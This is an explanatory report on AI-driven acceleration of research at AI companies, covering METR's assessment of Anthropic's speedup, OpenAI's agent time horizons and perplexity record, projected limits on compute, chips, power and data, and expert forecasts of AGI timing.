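### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, each year brings an extra year's worth of progress at the old rate. AI would be responsible for 0.8 of that extra year, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. By the same calculation, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.24 times the old rate if the total speedup is 1.3 times, and to 2.6 times if the total is 3 times.

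Anthropic's public estimate was close to this. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the company's August risk report, in which Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This is compatible with METR's central estimate, because the overall pace can double even if AI alone would less than double it. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi.

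The private version of the August report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the total exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. These figures matter because Anthropic treats a doubling caused by AI as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

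The 80% is hard to check. The timing only partly supports it, because METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part when the speedup began in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, staff using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

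Code output is a less subjective but disputed measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies a more than twofold rise in each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though not all his colleagues agree. For example, if coding takes a third of researchers' time and that share stays fixed as they write more code, an eightfold rise in code would double their output, because the cube root of eight is two. If half the new lines were padding, output would rise about 1.6-fold.

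Researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments, so overall progress speeds up less than their productivity does. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses Anthropic's earlier claim that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed, or about 40-fold. On that estimate, if each percentage increase in productivity has the same effect at every level, a 12-fold gain would make progress about 1.6 times as fast. According to the post, a 40-fold gain would probably bring much more than a doubling, so the effect of a 12-fold gain could be considerably larger. The same staff survey can therefore support different estimates of progress.

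A doubling also doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this would require each point on Epoch's ECI to raise research productivity by at least 15%, and that the actual gain is 9%. If Anthropic's index rises 29 points in a year, 15% a point compounds to a gain of nearly 60-fold, while 9% a point compounds to about 12-fold. The 12-fold figure matches what staff report, but the two estimates aren't independent, since the 9% also relies partly on what engineers say. Anthropic's index also isn't identical to Epoch's. Still, even if the staff's estimate is accurate, the gain would be below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

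A loop below the threshold can still double the pace, as long as people keep adding compute and labour. METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in its current one.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR's conclusions depended on the removed material, and METR was allowed to disclose both this and the existence of the redactions.

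Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

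Even with the full evidence, the answer wouldn't be obvious. METR and Anthropic's researchers found several plausible interpretations of much of the redacted material, and METR's own staff disagreed. Outsiders reading METR's conclusion can't tell whether another analyst with the same files would have reached it.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety research and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the process, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

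It isn't clear whether a company would want to overstate or understate its progress. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might like to hear about fast progress, but a high estimate also raises questions about safety. METR says in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration.

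Anthropic's data can still correct outsiders' errors. They showed that unreleased models were above the public trend, which nobody could have known otherwise. They can also rule out explanations, such as faster growth in compute. They are much weaker evidence about causes, because Anthropic has no comparable division that works without AI. Surveys can't fill that gap. METR's (2026) review of the company's February risk report found that the staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

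Outside testers can check part of METR's finding if Anthropic releases Models 2, 3 and 4. If the models' scores on Epoch's public index fall on the old trend, the 1.9 figure will have come from Anthropic's choice of benchmarks. Scores above that trend would confirm the speedup but would not show that AI caused it.

### Unaided research work at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI publishes more about how its staff use AI. Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives the share of research tasks that agents complete without human intervention. The first two rows of the table below come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The last two rows apply METR's formula to those success rates, assuming that all tasks in a group have the same length, in the middle of the group's range (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

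| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's benchmark trend. The 80% horizon has barely changed, because success has risen most on longer tasks. The 80% estimate is weak because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the data. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

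Naam concentrates on the 80% horizon. He uses each model's ECI score to estimate its horizon on METR's benchmark, then compares that estimate with the companies' reports of real work. The benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times the one he derives from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid progress, predicted a horizon more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

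In his other comparison, he estimates that the best model available on 1 September has a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The 80% horizon would therefore be about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents, close to the 16 in the table, and about nine minutes for Google's. The ratios depend heavily on which model he uses for the benchmark estimate, but even the lower ones are large.

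Part of the gap may come from how Naam converts ECI scores into estimated benchmark horizons. A five-point error in a score would change the estimated horizon by about a factor of two, so an error of about 25 points would be needed to explain the whole factor of 33. The gap is smaller but still wide at a 50% success rate, where METR estimates GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours, 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table.

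In an addendum, Naam answers three objections. One is that the ECI may be the wrong measure. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but this can't explain the 33-fold gap between estimates for the same models. The strongest objection is that an agent may be unable to complete some real tasks unaided, for instance because it lacks permission or because the instructions leave out something only the researcher knows.

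Even a small share of such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible at any length, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to complete 80% overall. With the slope METR found for Opus 4.5, that cuts the horizon by a factor of 11. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent would have an 80% horizon. So the 33-fold gap could come largely from how companies assign work. But failures caused by missing information still matter to anyone hoping to hand over whole projects.

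The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. From August to October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run and serve models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the update, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may also have given agents harder work as the models improved. If so, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

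According to the same report, the agents' daily working time per researcher grew elevenfold, from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. The median researcher's use of agents cost about $2,400 a day in October, at OpenAI's customer prices. Researchers still credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with the agents.

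OpenAI's overall progress has sped up much less than its use of agents has grown. Its internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch finds for the frontier since late 2024. If the two versions are comparable, that is a speedup of about 1.2 times. OpenAI had warned in its September post that progress probably wouldn't keep pace with measures such as the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

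OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If a team of six with agents is as useful as a team of ten without them, the agents add about two-thirds to the team's labour. This is a smaller gain than the 12-fold one that Anthropic's staff report, perhaps because the question made people think about what they would lose.

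### Why research can speed up while unaided tasks stay short

Suppose a project takes a researcher 40 hours, 30 of which go on small jobs that take about ten minutes each. If agents take over these jobs and the researcher spends ten hours checking and correcting their work, the project takes 20 hours, even though no agent handles more than ten minutes of human work on its own. This is consistent with METR's interviews at Anthropic, where staff said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, with only early signs of AI making important contributions without help.

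The two sides also measure different work. METR's doubling comes from an index of well-specified tasks with answers that software or another model can grade. Naam's horizons include tasks with vague requests, missing context and unfamiliar code. METR says it may be overstating Anthropic's progress if the speedup applies only to well-specified tasks that can be graded this way.

A low horizon can also rise quickly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take a year and a half at METR's current rate of one every 3.6 months. The lag would stay constant if both horizons kept doubling at that rate, but Naam argues that it is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts had implied.

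OpenAI could give agents the same mix of tasks for another year to test Naam's claim that real work is falling further behind. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes would reach two hours by October 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, but only about 19 minutes at the rate in the table. A result near two hours would refute the claim. If the result were near 19 minutes while benchmark scores kept climbing, it would mean that the benchmarks are a poor guide to research that needs no supervision.

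METR's explanation would be doubtful if companies that made little use of agents had sped up as much as Anthropic, because AI would then be unlikely to be the main cause. It would also be weaker if Anthropic's pace fell back while its use of AI kept growing. A short 80% horizon wouldn't refute it, since people can work faster even with agents they have to supervise.

### OpenAI's record of prediction error

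On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure that doesn't depend on tasks at all. *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows how well the company's base models, before any reasoning training, predict text they haven't seen. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. The log-perplexity is the average

L = −(1/n)·Σ ln pᵢ

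where n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is e^L. If a model always gives the right token a probability of 50%, L is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the 13 models OpenAI disclosed. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

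Before its recent drop, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose about a hundredfold. Someone who judged AI by perplexity alone would have seen a plateau while its ability to complete tasks grew exponentially. Reasoning, the main source of that growth, doesn't improve perplexity.

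The record therefore partly supports the two-part S-curve of Ge and colleagues, in which base models level off around the end of 2024 and reasoning takes over. It doesn't support the curve's prediction that base models would then stay close to their ceiling, because in 2026 OpenAI's base models began to improve faster than at any time since GPT-3.5.

The size of the speedup is uncertain, partly because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens with GPT-4o. If a new method splits the same text into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will have about 5% more loss per token. At a log-perplexity of 0.90, that adds 0.047, enough to cancel two years of progress at the old rate. thezvi says OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. If it didn't, and the difference was this large, the speedup would be closer to fourfold than sevenfold. Toby Ord also suspects that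 the shape of the curve comes from the measurement. OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. The test data come from OpenAI's own code, so later models might also predict them better because they trained on similar code.

The exponent of 0.063 mentioned earlier, which relates avoidable loss to compute, roughly indicates how much more compute the new rate would require if methods stayed the same. If all of the loss were avoidable, a fall from 0.90 to 0.744 in one year would need about 20 times as much compute. If a loss of 0.5 were unavoidable, it would need about 2,600 times as much. The exponent comes from other data and may not apply to OpenAI's code. But training compute has grown only about fivefold a year, so more compute alone probably can't explain the drop.

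OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. This is a reason to doubt METR's 80% guess for Anthropic. If older investments produced results at OpenAI in early 2026, they may have done so at Anthropic too. Pachocki expects AI's contribution to grow and thinks AI could produce a surge of major advances in training as soon as 2027.

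He also lists the measure's weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Its floor, the error that no model can avoid, is also unknown. Pachocki expects perplexity to improve more slowly near the floor, but he expects each small gain there to bring a larger leap in ability. If he is right, the perplexity curve will flatten while AI keeps advancing. A real plateau in ability could also flatten the curve, so telling the two apart would require measuring what the models can do.

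## Projections and expert forecasts for the next several years

AI companies have kept up their pace by using more money, chips, electricity, text and researchers every year. None of these inputs can keep multiplying forever, and most projections put the first serious shortage between 2028 and the early 2030s. A shortage could slow progress without causing a plateau.

The third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), published on 10 November 2026, is the latest broad review of these limits. AI100 is a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's conclusion that scaling, the use of ever more compute and data, is running into limits on both. The frontier is therefore shifting towards reasoning and towards computing power used while a model works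 on an answer. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more.

In this forecast, one method gives way to others, much like Kurzweil's series of S-curves. The panel expects the next five years to be as surprising as the last five if the current pace holds. It doesn't predict a plateau.

### How long spending can keep up

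Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, while compute per dollar has grown 49% a year. Spending therefore has to grow by a factor of 5/1.49, or about 3.4, each year to make up the difference. The table assumes that a training run costs $1 billion in 2026. Its last column uses Epoch AI's older estimate that price-performance improves by 30% a year.

| Year | Training compute | Cost of a run (49% a year) | Cost of a run (30% a year) |
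|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1× | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 2027 | 5× | $3.4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 2028 | 25× | $11 billion | $15 billion |
| 2029 | 125× | $38 billion | $57 billion |
| 2030 | 625× | $127 billion | $219 billion |
| 2031 | 3,125× | $426 billion | $842 billion |
| 2032 | 15,625× | $1.4 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

A run uses only part of a data centre's working life, but a company also has to pay for the rest, and the whole site costs roughly ten times the run's share. By that ratio, the 2027 run needs a data centre costing $34 billion, about the price of New Carlisle. The 2028 run needs one costing $113 billion, which is more than Google, Microsoft or Meta earned in a year when they began building at this scale. The 2030 run needs one costing $1.3 trillion. Fivefold growth becomes hard to fund for a single company from about 2028, and for anybody from about 2030.

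The starting cost is a guess, but if it is wrong by a factor of ten, the dates move by less than two years. Companies could also run the same hardware for longer, as they have been doing, but a three-month run that kept lengthening at the past rate would take 16 months by 2030.

OpenAI's own projections suggest a slowdown at a similar date, with the company's compute growing at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. The Information reported these projections in September 2025, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses them.

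Spending could fall short earlier if investors lose patience. Constantin quotes the AI100 panel as saying that "AI is not yet paying its way", because its effect doesn't show up in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Newcomer reported that 80% of respondents to a spot poll at an AI industry summit in November 2026 thought the industry was in a bubble that would probably deflate in 2027 or later. The respondents were founders and investors at one event, so the poll is weak evidence about timing. A crash wouldn't necessarily end the trend. If spending halved once and then resumed its old growth, training compute would fall about five months behind schedule.

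If spending levelled off for good, cheaper hardware would still raise training compute, at a quarter of the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

### Chips, electricity and text

Chip production could limit the growth of AI computing, however much developers spend. In early 2025, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, still used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. By one estimate, it could comfortably make five times as many AI chips, but making 50 times as many would be a huge challenge. If output grew 1.69-fold a year, the rate at which developers have added chips to their training runs, it would reach five times the early 2025 level in early 2028 and 50 times in mid-2032. AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, so a memory shortage could delay a data centre even if it had enough processors.

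Construction time is another limit. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that compute scaling would slow because of increasing lead times, the delays between deciding to build something and being able to use it. At fivefold growth a year, training compute rises tenfold every 17 months. If each tenfold larger data centre took three years to build, and companies started one only after finishing the last, growth would drop to about 2.2-fold a year however much money they had. Companies can start the next site early, but they then have to commit money before they know how good the current models will be.

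An early-2025 projection had AI chips using at least 4% of the US electricity supply by 2028. The world's stock of Nvidia computing power grows 2.3-fold a year, or tenfold in just under three years. At that rate, without more efficient chips, AI would need at least 40% of the US supply by about the end of 2030, and power would become a severe limit. More efficient chips or building data centers in other countries would delay this.

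A shortage of text may be the first limit developers reach. Chan and colleagues noted that, in one projection, internet data grows too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. If developers split extra compute evenly between larger models and more text, fivefold annual growth in compute requires about 2.2 times as much text each year, far more than people write. Models can produce text, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that synthetic data is still not replacing real data in the first stage of training. The shortage matters less where a program can check a model's answers.

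Outsiders may not notice right away when an input runs short. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest systems. Reported model sizes have stayed near a trillion parameters for three years, but this may not reflect a real plateau because the leading companies have stopped reporting parameter counts.

### Deliberate slowdowns

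Governments or companies could also slow AI on purpose, and projections of resources can't predict when. Local opposition is already having an effect. Constantin reports that in early November 2026 US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A town that refuses a data centre may only push it somewhere else, but finding another site adds to lead times.

The effect on the curve depends on the kind of slowdown. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, and everyone stops for six months and then continues at the old rate, time horizons at every later date would be about a third of what they would otherwise have been. On a logarithmic chart, the line would resume six months later with the same slope. The lag would shrink if companies kept buying chips during the pause, since they could then train a much larger model as soon as it ended. A permanent limit on how fast training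 compute may grow would make the line less steep. Only a cap on model size or an indefinite ban would produce a plateau, and only if better algorithms couldn't get around it.

A plateau of that kind would not be evidence of how capable AI could become. Someone who predicts flattening because of physical limits would be right about the curve's shape but wrong about its cause.

### From slower compute to slower progress

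*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how much a compute shortage would delay AI. The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A·C)

The second describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The parameter λ measures how much experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that algorithms can improve at a constant rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β. So in the long run, A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If experiments and training take fixed shares of a company's compute, growth in A·C speeds up and slows down with growth in compute.

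The last step is to assume that F is a power law, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. Under this assumption, if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the horizon.

To check the power law, the study compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the training methods within a family are nearly the same. Tenfold more compute raised the horizon about 2.8-fold. A single slope shared by both families accounted for 91% of the variation within them, and for 95% after adjusting for how much text each model was trained on relative to its size. The gains were slightly smaller for the largest models.

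With OpenAI's projected compute, the model forecasts a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the forecast date is seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder targets because more of the remaining growth happens after the slowdown. For example, if the growth rate halves in 2028, a target that the old trend would have reached in 2029 comes one year late, and a target for 2032 comes four years late. If the tailing off in the largest models is real, even a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

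The projection's starting point is already out of date. At one doubling every seven months from GPT-5's original 137 minutes, a 40-hour horizon would have come in early 2028, but METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra reached about a work week in September 2026. The assumption that horizon growth is proportional to growth in training compute is also somewhat in doubt. Horizons have grown roughly twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period, without a matching speedup in training compute, and METR is confident that compute didn't cause the speedup at Anthropic. Part of the recent progress must have come from something the model leaves out, so a compute shortage might slow progress less than the model predicts. But the old proportion could return if the extra progress was a one-off gain from reasoning training.

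The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. It assumes that experiments are the bottleneck, so adding researchers, whether human or AI, doesn't help. In a version that includes human researchers but not AI ones, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

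### AGI by about 2030, or slower progress

Several of these limits fall within a few years of 2030, which has led to a popular argument that either AI reaches AGI by about then or progress slows. Compute can't keep multiplying without trillion-dollar investments. The research workforce can't keep growing at this pace either. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and a few more tenfold increases would exhaust the supply of qualified people. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each rose by 50% a year instead of tripling, a gain that used to take two and a half years would take almost seven.

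The argument implies that a forecaster can give AGI a substantial chance of arriving within a few years and still expect a long wait if it doesn't. Suppose the chance of AGI is 10% in each year from 2027 to 2030, while inputs grow quickly, and 3% a year afterwards. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is then 34%, but by the end of 2040 it is only 52%, compared with 77% if the yearly chance had stayed at 10%.

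The argument's weak point is that it treats AGI and a slowdown as alternatives. AI can generate revenue and help with research long before it counts as AGI, and both would ease the shortages that the argument relies on. The inputs also run short at different times, so progress could slow gradually over the 2030s. Slower progress could still reach AGI. If AI were one doubling short of AGI when the slowdown began, quadrupling METR's current doubling time would delay AGI by less than a year.

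### The Lindy argument

All these projections require a model of what drives AI. For people who distrust every such model, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests Lindy's law, which holds that a process will probably continue for about as long as it already has. In his example, a visitor to a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour, but one is quite likely if the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago.

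Alexander dates the era of scaling to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. By his rule it has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two. The formula is

P(the trend ends within s years) = 1 − t/(t + s)

where t is its age. With t = 7 and s = 2, that is 1 − 7/9.

The formula assumes that we are looking at the trend at a random point in its life, so the share of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A trend that has lasted seven years will end within the next two only if more than seven-ninths of its life has passed, and the chance of that is two-ninths. Under this assumption, the trend's total length follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. Alexander says he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means for AI.

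The chance that the trend ends soon depends on the exponent. Alexander says that a process lasts as long again "on average", but with an exponent of 1 this holds only for the median remaining time, because the mean is infinite. If the mean is another seven years, the exponent is 2, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

The starting date matters even more:

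| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance it ends within 2 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 67% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 36% |
| Transformers, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 31% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 20% |
| Jurvetson's hardware record | 128 years | 1.5% | 3% |

A defender can reply that the start date depends on which trend is being forecast, so someone forecasting large language models has no reason to start with Victorian calculators. But that reply also favours starting in 2024 rather than 2019, because Lindy's law predicts when a trend will change shape, and METR's trend changed shape in 2024, when it became steeper. Since speeding up counts as a change of shape, the 22% includes the chance that progress speeds up again as well as the chance of a plateau.

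A second objection is that we know roughly what a data centre costs and how much electricity there is, so we don't need to treat AI as a process we know nothing about. Alexander agrees that understanding the process is better than relying on the rule, but he thinks forecasters who try to understand it expect scaling to continue for another few years. He aims the rule at people who reject those forecasters' models but predict a plateau anyway. It is a good argument against them, but it doesn't refute someone who has calculated that scaling will reach a limit in, say, 2028.

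The estimated chance that the trend ends soon may also be too low, because people may ask how long a trend will last mainly towards its end, when a boom is largest. If everyone asked in the second half of a trend's life, the chance that it ends within two years would double to 44%. There is no obvious way to find out whether this is true of AI. The fact that AI progress has lasted long enough to attract attention isn't a problem in itself, because the formula already accounts for the seven years.

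Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies the same rule to the claim that language models can't become AGI without a new method. Transformers arrived nine years ago and modern deep learning arrived sixteen years ago. The rule therefore gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as Transformers within three years, and the same chance of one as large as deep learning within about five years. So even people who think AGI needs another breakthrough can't be confident that AGI is far off.

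Easy discoveries come first, which should make the next breakthrough slower. Alexander answers that the number of researchers has grown quickly enough to compensate. He also expects companies to have alternatives ready and to lose only a few months if scaling fails, since the computing power for a new method will already exist. This second claim is much less secure, because a technology that reaches its limit doesn't always have a successor. For example, no faster engine followed the ramjet.

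### What the forecasters expect

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) presents forecasts from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. In November 2026, the forecasters all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters want one and call for an industry-wide pause.

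METR's assessment of Anthropic was their biggest single reason. From it they estimate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about what 80% of a doubling comes to on a logarithmic scale. They then tried several ways of extending the trend:

- A straight-line extension of how well AI chooses research directions gives July or September 2027.
- Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated give late 2027.
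- Staff reports of their own productivity, extended exponentially, give mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's 1.7, gives a median of February 2027.

The first three methods don't assume that automation will speed up progress beyond its current rate, so the forecast of about 2027 doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion having begun. But the methods aren't independent, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic. If METR's true factor is 1.3, which METR wouldn't find surprising, most of the dates move back together. The February date is the least convincing, because even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup this large by November. A model that misses by that much may have other errors, and keeping only the runs that match wouldn't fix those errors.

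The Forecasting Research Institute polls AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert predicted AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel gave that assumption an 80% chance, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

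In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a site that combines predictions from the public, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The four-year gap is due entirely to the difference in definition.

| Forecast | Prediction | Main condition | About |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown | Date, with acceleration in the full model |
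| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI in 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 | Date |
| Metaculus | First general AI in 2032 | Site's definition | Date |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | One-month horizon in 2033 | No software-only singularity | Shape and date |
| Astral Codex Ten | 22% chance the trend ends within two years | No knowledge of causes | Shape |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Anything from plateau to acceleration | None | Shape |

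A predicted date for AGI is weak evidence of which curve the forecaster expects. Someone could expect AGI in 2050 because they think progress will level off in 2030 and restart later, or because they think steady exponential growth will take that long to reach it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers every shape in this dispute without a judgment on which is most likely. Ord is among the few who predict a shape, and wrote in 2026 that he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027.

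### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until it arrives, but forecasters also predict steps along the way, and recently they have mostly underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute says benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be about 20 times as long.

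Metaculus forecasters revised their AGI timelines more than anyone else. In the four years to early 2025, their average estimate of the time until AGI fell from 50 years to five. At least one of those estimates must be badly wrong, but we can't tell which from the change alone.

The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted events happening sooner than its authors' median forecasts, though close to what most of them considered the single most likely timing. When they later graded it, progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI's contribution to research was only 17% of what they had predicted, and revenue was at 80%, though revenue has since overtaken the scenario. In August 2026, the group moved its dates slightly earlier and said it felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months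 later, METR's estimate put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario, and the group moved its dates again.
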